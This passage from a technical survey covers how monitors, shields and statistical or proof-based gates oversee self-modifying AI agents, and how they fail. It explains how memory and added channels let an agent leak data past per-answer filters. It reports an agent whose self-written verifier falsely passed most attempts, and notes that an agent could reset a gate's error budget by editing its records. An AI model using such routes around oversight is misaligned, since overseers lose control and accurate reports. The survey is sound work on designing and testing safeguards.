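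The construction also assumes that errors are rare. If $k$ is at least 2 and the controller makes another error too soon after the first, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the rules but may change the controller's outputs unnecessarily. If a successor makes frequent errors, the shield could therefore become safe but useless, and might keep both lights red indefinitely. Bloem and colleagues mention a variant that restarts the recovery period instead of entering the fail-safe mode.

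Other shields depend on a model of how actions affect the environment. The safety guarantee in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) holds only if the real states and actions correspond to those in the shield's model. Self-modification can break this correspondence even when the outside world stays the same. If a successor redefines the command "forward" so that the robot moves twice as far, the shield predicts the wrong position.

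*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects violated assumptions while it runs and repairs its specification. This could help a shield keep up with a changing agent. But the shield can detect only violations of assumptions that its specification states, and people also have to verify and protect the repair procedure.

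### Situations that nobody tested

Most monitors have not been formally proven to work, and people rely on them because they performed well in tests. Those results apply to the system as it was when tested. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that improve through their own experience and lists the safety assumptions that different changes can invalidate. The table below simplifies that list. A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements, and a world model predicts the effects of its actions.

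| What changes | Assumption that may fail | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or estimate of the robot's state | The controller stays within the expected limits, delays and uncertainty | Limits and timing, in monitored trials |
| World model or training data | Predicted contacts and failure rates match reality | Predictions for cases kept out of training |
| Reward or judge | High scores mean safe, intended behaviour | Results on protected tests, and cases where judges disagree |
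| Memory, skills or reset routine | Skills start from suitable conditions and end in recoverable ones | Compatibility, and recovery as a separate test |
| Training or research code | Access limits, spending limits and the isolation of tests still hold | Write restrictions, unchanged tests and external stops |

A monitor may detect danger as well as before but act too late because the system it watches has become faster. Suppose a monitor halts a robot arm 0.2 seconds after a hand comes within 20 cm. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 cm in that time and stops safely. If the arm later learns to move at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 30 cm in that time, so it hits the hand before the monitor can stop it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for checking detection errors, response delays and the possibility of recovery together whenever the policy, the monitor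 or the backup controller changes.

The same numerical limit can also permit different behavior after the system changes. Luo and colleagues cite a method called FAN that updates the scale used to express a robot's commands. If a monitor permits commands up to half the full range, and that range grows from 10 cm to 20 cm, the longest permitted movement doubles from 5 cm to 10 cm.

Luo and colleagues also report a result from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested language-model agents that write control programs for robots and keep useful code and notes for later tasks. In one simulated setting, the agents had no outside judge and had to write their own checks of success. In the first session of one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 wrote a program, called a verifier, to decide whether the robot had put an object in the right place. The agent saved the verifier, which was wrong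 on 91% of the 699 later attempts it passed.

The agent calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and nothing moved in any of them, so a program that just detected movement would have classified all three correctly. Three failures would have been too few even if they had been typical, because a verifier that misses 63% of failures still has about a 5% chance of catching three in a row.

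The robot stopped as soon as the verifier reported success, so 637 later attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. These attempts probably correspond to the wrong verdicts, since 637 is 91% of 699. The agent also recorded the verifier's conclusion in its notes as established, so later sessions relied on it too. Overall, this run succeeded on 4.6% of its tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without that verifier.

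The 91% is the share of the verifier's "success" verdicts that were wrong, not its miss rate, so it depends partly on how often the robot failed. If a robot succeeds on 9% of its attempts, a verifier that always returns "success" will also be wrong 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that runs with the same set-up often end with very different scores, so the verifier may not explain the whole difference.

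SEAR is also not a direct test of a protected monitor, because the agent wrote the verifier itself and the verifier judged success rather than safety. The verifier may have been unreliable from the beginning, with the poor calibration hiding this. But using a kernel to protect it from later edits would only have preserved the mistake, because nothing in the process required anyone to check the saved verdict again.

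### Limits that memory undermines

An owner may limit what an agent can do in each episode, meaning one job from start to finish. If the agent may give one yes-or-no answer per episode and forgets everything afterwards, the owner has to consider only two possible messages. If memory links 20 episodes, the agent can combine its answers into any of $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible messages.

An agent without memory could produce the same sequence of yes-or-no answers, but each answer would depend only on the input in that episode. An agent with memory can store a long message and keep track of how much it has sent across episodes. Seventeen yes-or-no answers can communicate any whole-dollar salary below $131,072, although no single answer reveals much. A filter that checks each answer separately could therefore work as designed and still fail to stop the agent from revealing the salary.

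Memory also weakens limits on inputs. Suppose the company shows its agent only the total payroll for each month. If one employee leaves and nothing else changes, an agent that remembers the previous month's total can subtract the new one to find that person's monthly salary. Limits on actions have the same weakness, since a limit of $100 per purchase does not prevent 20 purchases totaling $2,000.

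The problem grows if the agent can open new channels. With $c$ channels that each carry $b$ bits per episode, $n$ episodes allow

$$2^{cbn}$$

different messages. A second yes-or-no channel raises the number of possible messages over 20 episodes from about a million to about a trillion. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat it as a safety question whether a system can change the number, performance or nature of its channels. They warn that a system might deceive itself by manipulating its inputs, or gain unexpected power by altering the parts through which it acts. For the company, this means that a limit on each known channel is not a limit on the agent.

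The monitor therefore needs to remember at least as much as the agent does. It could keep a running total of purchases, or allow only ten yes-or-no answers about the payroll over the agent's lifetime, which would leave 1,024 possible sequences. After the tenth answer, the agent could no longer help with payroll questions. To keep a running total, the monitor must also recognise which answers concern the payroll, which may be difficult if the agent can choose its own wording.

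Erasing the agent's memory between episodes is simpler. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that some adaptive systems need a reset anyway because they may malfunction after changing themselves. They also list running for a long time without a reset as a risk, because it gives a system more time to drift from its design or carry out plans its operator has overlooked. But a reset erases useful lessons, and it works only if the agent has not left notes elsewhere, such as in a shared folder.

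### Testing the monitor again after each change

The natural remedy is to test the monitor again after every accepted modification. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. This involves identifying which certificates, filter settings, time limits and test cases the change has invalidated. The paper also warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived. For example, if the company's agent completes more jobs after an edit, the owner can't conclude from this that the checkers still work.

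Such tests could send harmless markers through each channel, as Liao did, and check that the right decisions follow. They would also need to include fresh examples of the successor's behaviour. When a monitor often intervenes successfully, it can hide that the system behind it is getting worse, so *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends that logs distinguish the actions a robot proposed from those it carried out.

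Even to show with 95% confidence that one checker misses fewer than 1% of unsafe actions, the company must run these tests on about 300 representative unsafe actions without a miss. If a successor appears every day, that adds up to more than 100,000 a year. The examples must also represent the new successor's behavior, which nobody has yet observed. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, propose a conservative way to use an old system's failure history when assessing its replacement. This could reduce new testing, but they acknowledge that such arguments are harder to apply to software than to mechanical systems.

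Luo and colleagues suggest recording which component versions each check covered. When one of them changes, the owner marks the check as out of date and repeats it. For example, a new tool format would require retesting the filter, while a change to an unrelated note might not. However, the record contains only the dependencies somebody has thought of, and many of the failures Liao describes involved a dependency that developers had overlooked. Duan found that learned predictors could often identify, before any testing, which activation monitors were most likely to fail, which would help an owner decide which monitors to test first.

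They also give a general condition for when a reusable component repays its cost. If $C_0$ is the cost of building it, $s_i$ the saving from use number $i$, and $m_i$ the cost of maintaining it for that use, then it pays only if

$$\sum_i (s_i - m_i) > C_0$$

before some change makes it obsolete. None of the studies they reviewed estimates these quantities. But the condition suggests why frequent self-modification is a problem, since each change may add a round of testing to $m_i$ and shorten the component's useful life. The same trade-off applies to the agent's edits. If each daily edit saves two hours of work but needs three hours of testing, the edits may not be worth making. The company could install a week's edits together and test once, but it would get the benefits later and have more trouble finding the edit responsible for a failed test.

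The owner also has to decide what happens when a test fails. A modification gate normally rejects the proposal and keeps the current version, but *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this does not help if the current version also fails. In its experiments on agents with edited components, full validation at the start did not prevent later failures when permissions came to depend on new conditions. Keeping the current version could therefore leave a known failure in operation, so the owner needs a third option, such as suspending the affected tool until some version passes.

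Tests written before a system changes cannot cover every new behaviour. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that rechecks earlier cases before it accepts an agent's new instructions, and notes that the gate cannot detect when behaviour those cases never tested gets worse. Somebody has to write tests for the new behaviour. The agent may be able to do this most easily because it already has information about its new tools, but somebody then has to check that its tests are good enough.

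An agent can produce tests that are too easy without intending to deceive, as Wang and colleagues' experiments with real robots show. The agents reset the scene between practice attempts, so they chose the situations they practised in. Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row. When a human operator then set up ten new scenes for each resulting program, only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four each. In one task, 10 of 64 practice starts required the robot to turn the object by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes.

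*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires developers to declare automatic acceptance tests before they add a new capability. They therefore cannot choose the tests after seeing the results, but the tests may still leave out an important case. Luo and colleagues add that testing a new judge only on outcomes it helped select would be circular. They recommend using evidence that the proposed change cannot rewrite, such as physical trials, protected sensor records or human review.

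As with Exo's guardian, the company could let its agent add tests but not remove old ones, and have people outside the project write others. Network records that the agent cannot edit would show whether a file had left the company, so the testers would not have to rely on the agent's account. They would have no such record of a subtler harm, such as misleading advice to a customer, and would have to judge it themselves. Luo and colleagues inferred their recommendations from failures in earlier studies. They say that how to test the recommendations over several generations of a self-revising robot is still an open problem.

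## Statistical tests on each proposed modification

Most modification gates use test scores, a reviewing model's assessment or measurements of the new weights to estimate whether a proposed change is safe. They cannot prove that it is, so some of their decisions are wrong.

The false acceptance rate of such a gate, $\delta$, is the share of unsafe changes it accepts, and its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe changes it accepts. Making a gate stricter usually lowers both rates. A gate that rejects everything has $\delta = 0$ but also TPR $= 0$, so the agent never improves.

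### How small errors add up

If a gate accepts each unsafe change with probability $\delta$, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of $n$ unsafe changes is

$$1-(1-\delta)^n.$$

If each test independently has a probability $\delta = 0.001$ of accepting an unsafe modification, the probability of accepting at least one in 1,000 unsafe proposals is 63%. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, the agent reaches 1,000 unsafe proposals after about 10,000 proposals in total. That takes 27 years at one proposal a day, or five weeks at one every five minutes.

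The company could make its gate stricter over time. If the false acceptance rate for the $n$th proposal is $0.05/[n(n+1)]$, the rates never add up to more than 0.05, however long the agent runs. The chance that the gate ever accepts an unsafe change is therefore at most 5%, even if its errors are correlated.

Medical statisticians studied this problem earlier in software that its makers keep updating. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon examined "bio-creep", in which a series of approved updates gradually makes a product worse. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under policies with no guaranteed error rate. Policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms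 in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that such control works only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

### Two conditions that conflict

A gate that grows ever stricter may end up accepting nothing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore asks for two things at once:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

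The first condition limits the total risk. The second means that if safe proposals keep coming, the expected number of accepted ones grows without limit.

The argument that these conflict starts from what the gate can observe. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of safe changes, as described by the features the gate reads, and $P^-$ the distribution of unsafe ones. The gate accepts whatever falls in some set $A$, so $\delta = P^-(A)$ and TPR $= P^+(A)$. Let $\ell = dP^+/dP^-$ be the likelihood ratio, which is high where safe changes are relatively common. Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by a product of two integrals. For any $\alpha > 1$ it gives

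$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \ell \, dP^- \;\le\; \Big(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big(\int_A dP^-\Big)^{1-1/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how much safe and unsafe changes differ in what the gate measures. It is finite only if every region that contains safe changes also contains unsafe ones.

Suppose the gate receives one number per change, and these numbers are normally distributed in each group, with means one standard deviation apart. Taking $\alpha = 3$ gives $\beta = 2/3$ and $C \approx 2.72$. A gate with $\delta = 0.001$ accepts at most 2.7% of safe changes, and one with $\delta = 0.000001$ accepts at most 0.027%.

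Now let the false acceptance rate fall as a power of $n$, so that $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p > 1$. The first condition holds, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C c^{\beta} n^{-p\beta}.$$

These terms have a finite sum if $p\beta > 1$, which holds when $\alpha > p/(p-1)$. If $C$ is still finite for such an $\alpha$, the second condition fails. In the bell-curve example with $\delta_n = 0.01/n^2$, the TPRs add up to less than 0.46, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over an endless run.

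The conflict does not arise for every schedule. As Scrivens acknowledges, rates such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ fall slowly enough that the best possible classifier may satisfy both conditions, and it does when the distributions are bell curves. The impossibility result therefore applies to power-law and faster schedules. Scrivens calls these the practically relevant ones, but an engineer could choose a slower one.

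### The ceiling over a million steps

No real agent runs forever, so the result for a finite number of steps matters more. With $N$ steps, a total risk budget $B$ and bell curves $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the most that any classifier can expect to accept is

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The best strategy spreads the budget evenly. For $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$ the ceiling is about 9 improvements in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. Scrivens compares the last figure with about 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes.

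The figure of 87 depends heavily on the assumed separation. The table below applies the same formula to other separations. The second column gives the error rate of the best classifier when it errs equally often on safe and unsafe changes.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Equal error rate | Ceiling, a million steps, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 31% | 87 |
| 2 | 16% | 2,950 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 39,800 |
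| 4.65 | 1% | 460,000 |

A gate that misjudges 31% of changes is very poor. If the company's gate were as accurate as its checkers, with a 1% error rate in both directions, the ceiling would be close to the verifier's figure. The curve would still flatten eventually, but at a million steps the gate would be hardly worse than the verifier.

A budget of 1 is also lenient, because if all million proposals are unsafe, it gives the same 63% chance as before of accepting at least one. The ceiling of 87 assumes that all million are safe. If some are safe and others unsafe, both the 63% and the 87 fall. The formula also counts a tiny adjustment as much as a breakthrough.

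The distributions may not stay fixed either, since a successor can propose different kinds of change from its predecessor. Scrivens extends the first theorem to changing distributions, as long as the difference between safe and unsafe changes stays bounded. The paper also offers the finite-horizon ceiling as an alternative that doesn't require fixed distributions, but the ceiling's formula contains a single fixed $\Delta$, so the ceiling would need a similar bound.

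### Accepting only small steps from a safe point

The proposed way out is to stop judging changes by their features and accept only those close to a version already known to be safe. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a safe controller for a robot. Its margin $m$ is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle across a fixed set of test journeys. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $s$ never moves the robot's path by more than $Ls$. The verifier accepts new weights $\theta$ only if

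$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| < r = m/L.$$

The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot can't hit anything on those journeys. This needs no statistics, and $\delta$ is zero if $m$ and $L$ are right.

The companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports a test of this on a controller with 240 weights. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated $L$ was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, none of them unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

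But these changes were 30 times smaller than the ones the competing classifiers had to judge, so the comparison of 500,000 with 87 is between steps of very different sizes. At the classifiers' step size, the verifier accepted no changes. The system can move further by verifying its new position, drawing a new ball around it and continuing. In one test on a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten such balls.

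The constant $L$ is a weak point. That arm test used estimated constants, and one of its five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also calculates bounds on $L$, rather than estimating it, for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but at the largest size this reduces the radius from 0.0238 to 0.00003. Nobody has yet calculated a practical bound for a large language model.

### The tests on language models

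Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 weights added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. The true positive rate, the share of all safe changes that fell inside the ball, was therefore 0.352.

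The result depends on an estimated $L$ of 0.168, which already includes a fivefold safety factor. With a margin of 16.31, the formula $m/L$ gives a radius of about 97. The test used 2.53 instead, because the experiment capped the radius at half the size of the weight vector, so it provides little evidence about the formula. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within a radius of 97, the estimate of $L$ was too low to guarantee safety at that distance. Fifty safe samples are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

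More importantly, perplexity is a poor definition of safety because a model can predict text well and still act harmfully. The verifier needs a measure of safety whose margin changes gradually as the weights change. Such a measure is easier to find for a robot that must avoid a wall than for an agent that writes emails.

The companion paper comes closer to a real safety test. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps and defined safety by the model's answers to adversarial prompts. With 10 prompts, the ball approved 158 steps, and the other 42 all passed a full check. With 50 prompts, the ball approved 151 steps, and the full check rejected 20 of the other 49. The final model in the 50-prompt test scored 0.98, which was not safe by the paper's own criterion.

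The paper's claim that the guarantee does not depend on the choice of prompts is hard to accept. In the first run, the radius came from a margin of 1.0, which appears to be the entire pass rate. If a pass rate of 0.98 counts as unsafe, the true margin is at most 0.02 and the radius should have been at least fifty times smaller.

### Does verification differ from classification?

The Hölder bound does not apply to the ball check, although the check is itself a rule that accepts any change in a certain set. The ball contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so the bound's overlap assumption is false there. If the bound did apply, $\delta = 0$ would force TPR $= 0$. A classifier that learned to measure the distance from $\theta_0$ would be exempt for the same reason.

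Whether the safe and unsafe groups overlap depends on the information the gate uses. In this model each set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so the groups don't overlap for a gate that can make full use of the weights, but they do once the gate reduces the weights to a few features. Scrivens names separable groups and restricted sets of changes as exceptions to the theorem. The paper concludes that safety gates should rest on verification instead of classification, but these exceptions are broader than that conclusion suggests.

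The companion's experiments do not settle the matter. All 18 classifier configurations failed the two conditions, including a network that classified every training example correctly. But a gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero always fails the first condition, however good it is. At a separation of 2, for instance, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for this reason. One gate that was retrained during the experiment instead rejected every change after step 42. Both papers are preprints by the same sole author, so the companion is not an independent replication.

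Besides classifiers, another alternative was a shield with access to the full simulation. It also accepted no unsafe changes, and it accepted 78 safe ones at the larger step size. Simulation was slow compared with the ball check, but 410 milliseconds is a short wait for a change that will affect every later job.

### Several gates that vote

The company might put three classifiers in its gate and accept a change when at least two of them approve. The changes that the combined gate accepts still form a single set $A$, so the Hölder bound applies. Scrivens makes this point about gates that require unanimity, and the same reasoning covers a majority.

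Voting can still help within the bound. If three gates err independently and each accepts 1% of unsafe changes and 80% of safe ones, the majority accepts about 0.03% of unsafe changes and 90% of safe ones. But when each gate is strict, voting rejects even more safe changes than a single gate would. If each gate accepts only 10% of safe changes, von Neumann's formula gives a majority acceptance rate of 2.8%.

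Gates that use different evidence can also improve the constants. Suppose three gates make independent measurements of different things, each with a separation of 1. Combined optimally, they have a separation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which raises the ceiling for a million steps from 87 to about 1,260. A vote would capture only part of this gain because it discards each gate's confidence. The gain is even smaller if all three gates use the same features or fail on the same changes.

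The same arithmetic suggests the simpler remedy of testing each proposal more than once. If one trial gives a separation of 1, then 23 independent trials give about 4.8, and the ceiling rises above 500,000. The bound applies to a fixed amount of evidence per proposal, and a gate can often collect more. However, repeated trials do not help detect a harm that none of them can trigger.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

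*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a modification only if a statistical test shows that the new version scores higher than the current one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine instead requires a proof that the change is useful.

The gate first freezes the proposal and sets the permitted error rate for its test. Only then does it draw fresh test cases and compare the two versions on them. With a total budget of 5%, the $k$th test may have an error rate of

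$$q_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Failed and interrupted tests use up their share too. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. The proposals may depend on earlier results, which suits an agent that learns from rejections.

This satisfies the first of Scrivens's conditions, but for modifications that bring no improvement rather than for unsafe ones. The budget protects safety only if the score measures safety. It also does not guarantee that the gate will accept any modification.

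Later tests need more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple test will detect a true improvement of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-b$ if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/q_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/b)}\right)^2.$$

Detecting an improvement of 0.02 with 90% probability takes about 59,000 comparisons in the first test and about 126,000 in the hundredth. The number grows slowly enough that a patient owner could keep testing, and more efficient tests may need fewer comparisons.

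If the evidence does not grow, acceptances eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove that when some constant $K$ limits how strongly the evidence in any one test can favour an improvement, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most $K$ times the budget. This resembles Scrivens's theorem, although the proof differs, and the paper notes that larger tests can fall outside it. With 512 yes-or-no observations per test, $K$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, so the bound does not indicate when acceptances would stop in practice.

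In one experimental workload, a gate that relied on a quick screening test accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The budgeted gate accepted none but used nearly nine times as many comparisons. A plain gate that allowed 5% error in every test also accepted no harmful changes, with slightly less work than the budgeted gate.

In simulations with many weak or useless proposals, the budgeted gate made at least one mistake in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the plain gate. However, nearly all the mistakes it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it missed a larger number of useful changes. Where improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, while the plain gate accepted 1.30.

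Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier. The gate installed one new version that was about 12 percentage points more accurate, then rejected a second that did better than the installed version on 401 cases and worse on 405. Two decisions are far too few to check a lifetime error rate. A later revision of the paper no longer counts several acceptances from earlier experiments as certified, because the recorded bounds do not support them.

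The agent must not be able to edit the test cases, the test code or the record of how much of the error budget has been used, since it could then restart the count at $k = 1$ and get a new budget. Changes in the test distribution are harder to deal with. Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for edits that change the conditions under which the gate tests them, but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

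### When the score is the wrong one

An overall score can rise while something that used to work breaks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore make a new version pass two tests, one for gains on tasks the agent had failed and another for changes on tasks it had done well. If the agent fails a share $Z$ of its tasks, the failed tasks add $G$ to its average score, and the others change by at most $d$ on average, the overall gain is at least

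$$G-(1-Z)d.$$

With $Z = 0.2$ and $d = 0.02$, the new version's gain on the failed tasks must exceed 0.016 plus an allowance for measurement error. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains become smaller than this allowance, and the rule can't confirm them. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the maximum, lets the gate confirm gains closer to a perfect score.

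A more basic difficulty is that proposals can depend on the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that consults the gate about itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Therefore, no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and nothing else across all possible programs. Using random verdicts with a limited error rate does not remove this limit, and keeping the gate's code secret only makes the troublesome program harder to find.

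This is a worst case, and it disappears if the gate judges only what a program does within a fixed time. But Moser and colleagues show that a time limit creates another problem, even without a clever program. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one more task fast enough to count but makes the agent unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

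Every one of these updates would pass a statistical gate at any chosen confidence level, because each raises the measured score. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. It is an open question how quickly the two scores can diverge when the agent adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

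## Proofs that a modification preserves a safety property

A statistical gate can accept a harmful modification, and the chance that it accepts at least one grows with the number of proposals. A valid proof rules out this error for the property it covers, as long as its assumptions are true. Exo's preservation proof has this advantage, but it concerns a mechanism that the agent cannot edit. Proving properties of the code that does change is harder.

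### Invariants when the code can change

Suppose the company's agent buys supplies through a small program that must never spend more than $2,000 in total. The program keeps a running total of its spending, starting at $0. For each request, it calculates what the total would be after the purchase. If the result is at most $2,000, it pays and updates the total. Otherwise it rejects the request.

To prove that the program obeys the limit, an engineer shows that "the total is at most 2,000" is an invariant. The statement is true at the start. If it is true before a request, it is true afterwards, because the program either checks the new total before paying or leaves the total unchanged. By induction, it is true after any number of requests.

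This argument assumes that the program still makes the same check at the millionth request. But most computers keep instructions in the same memory as data, so a program may be able to overwrite them. The limit itself is a number stored inside the comparison instruction. Call it $k$, and suppose the program can change it. If the program sets $k$ to 5,000, the total is still at most 2,000 immediately afterwards, so the rewrite does not break the invariant. The next purchase might. The invariant therefore has to cover the code as well as the data:

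$$\text{total} \le 2000 \quad\text{and}\quad k \le 2000.$$

A purchase preserves the safety property because the new total is at most the program's limit, $k$. A rewrite preserves it if the new $k$ is at most 2,000. The program could lower its limit for a quiet month and raise it again later, and the same proof would cover every version.

In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg extended this kind of reasoning to whole blocks of machine code. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* explains that their method allows for several blocks that may or may not be in memory at a given time. When the program starts executing at an address, one of the blocks approved for that address must be there.

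In the purchasing program, block A could compare each purchase with the limit, and block B could do the same but also ask an employee for approval. The program would switch between them by overwriting one with the other at the same address. To apply the method, the engineer would prove that A keeps the total within the limit, that B does too, and that the program never jumps to that address unless A or B is there in full. If the program jumped there halfway through the overwriting, it would run a mixture of A and B, and neither block's proof would apply.

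Myreen's own method treats code as data that is safe to execute. It uses Hoare triples, where $\{p\}\,c\,\{q\}$ means that if $p$ is true and the machine runs the code $c$, it will reach a state in which $q$ is true. The code normally stands apart from the conditions because nothing changes it. Myreen moves it inside them:

$$\{p\}\;c\;\{q\} \;=\; \{p * \mathrm{code}\ c\}\;\varnothing\;\{q * \mathrm{code}\ c\}.$$

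The symbol $*$ joins conditions about separate parts of the machine's state, and $\varnothing$ means that the proof takes no code for granted. The program is now part of the memory that the proof describes, so the code could also differ between the two conditions.

A further rule, the frame rule, allows an engineer to reason about one part of memory at a time:

$$\{p\}\;c\;\{q\} \;\Rightarrow\; \{p * r\}\;c\;\{q * r\}.$$

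The frame rule works because a triple is true only if the code leaves alone everything that its precondition $p$ does not mention. Suppose $r$ describes the bytes of the company's filter. If an engineer proves a triple for some self-modifying code without mentioning those bytes, $r$ still holds after the code runs, so the filter is intact. A protected kernel also keeps the filter intact, but it does so by blocking a write to the filter when an agent attempts it, whereas the frame rule lets the engineer prove beforehand that the code will not make such a write.

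Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. One version translates only the parts the program reaches. Each jump to an untranslated part starts as a call to the code generator, which translates that part and overwrites the call with a direct jump. The invariant allows each jump to take either form, as long as a direct jump leads to a correct translation and the generator is still in memory. Overwriting a call changes one permitted form into the other.

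The compiler's proof took 2,550 lines for a language with eight instructions, about twice as many as for a version that translates everything in advance. It also relied on about 8,000 lines of earlier work. The compiler is an easy case in one respect, because its changes never affect the result of the program it translates. An agent modifies itself to behave differently, so the engineer has to find a property, such as the spending limit, that holds across many behaviours.

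The proofs also need an accurate description of the machine. Processors keep copies of recent instructions, and may run an old copy after the program has overwritten the original. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg ignored this behaviour, but Myreen modelled it. Agents have a similar problem, since a program that edits its own file often keeps running the old version until somebody restarts it. Until then, a proof about the new file does not apply to the running agent.

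Few people work on such proofs. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) reports finding almost nothing on them beyond work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. Bukatin's search missed both of the studies above, which suggests that AI safety researchers and programming-language researchers rarely read each other's work. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for machine-checked proofs about real self-modifying code. Its detailed example is a toy program, and it gives only a sketch for a realistic program that patches other software as it runs.

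### The proposer writes the proof

A modification gate can check these proofs without having to find them itself. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) divides the work between a code consumer, such as an operating system, and an untrusted code producer. The consumer publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends its code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The consumer checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

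Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is routine because every line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The consumer therefore doesn't need to trust the producer or know how it found the proof. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check normally fails, and in the rare cases where it succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of an operating system that keeps a tag and a data word for each user process. Code submitted by a process may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not 0. The code might read the tag at address $a$, stop if it is 0, and otherwise write the data word at $a+8$.

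The consumer works backwards through the code and collects what each instruction needs in order to be safe. The last step needs permission to write at $a+8$. The test before it means that this matters only if the tag is not 0. The initial step needs permission to read at $a$. Together, these give the condition

$$\mathrm{rd}(a) \;\wedge\; \big(\text{tag} \ne 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(a+8)\big),$$

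where $\mathrm{rd}$ and $\mathrm{wr}$ stand for permission to read and write. The policy guarantees both parts, so the proof is short. If the code left out the test, the condition would require permission to write whatever the tag was. That does not follow from the policy, and the producer could not supply a valid proof.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then needed no further safety checks while they ran. A special assembler produced all the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. For programs with loops, somebody has to supply invariants, and no method can find proofs automatically for every program. Necula and Lee note that the producer may insert extra checks into its code to make a proof easier, though these slow the code somewhat.

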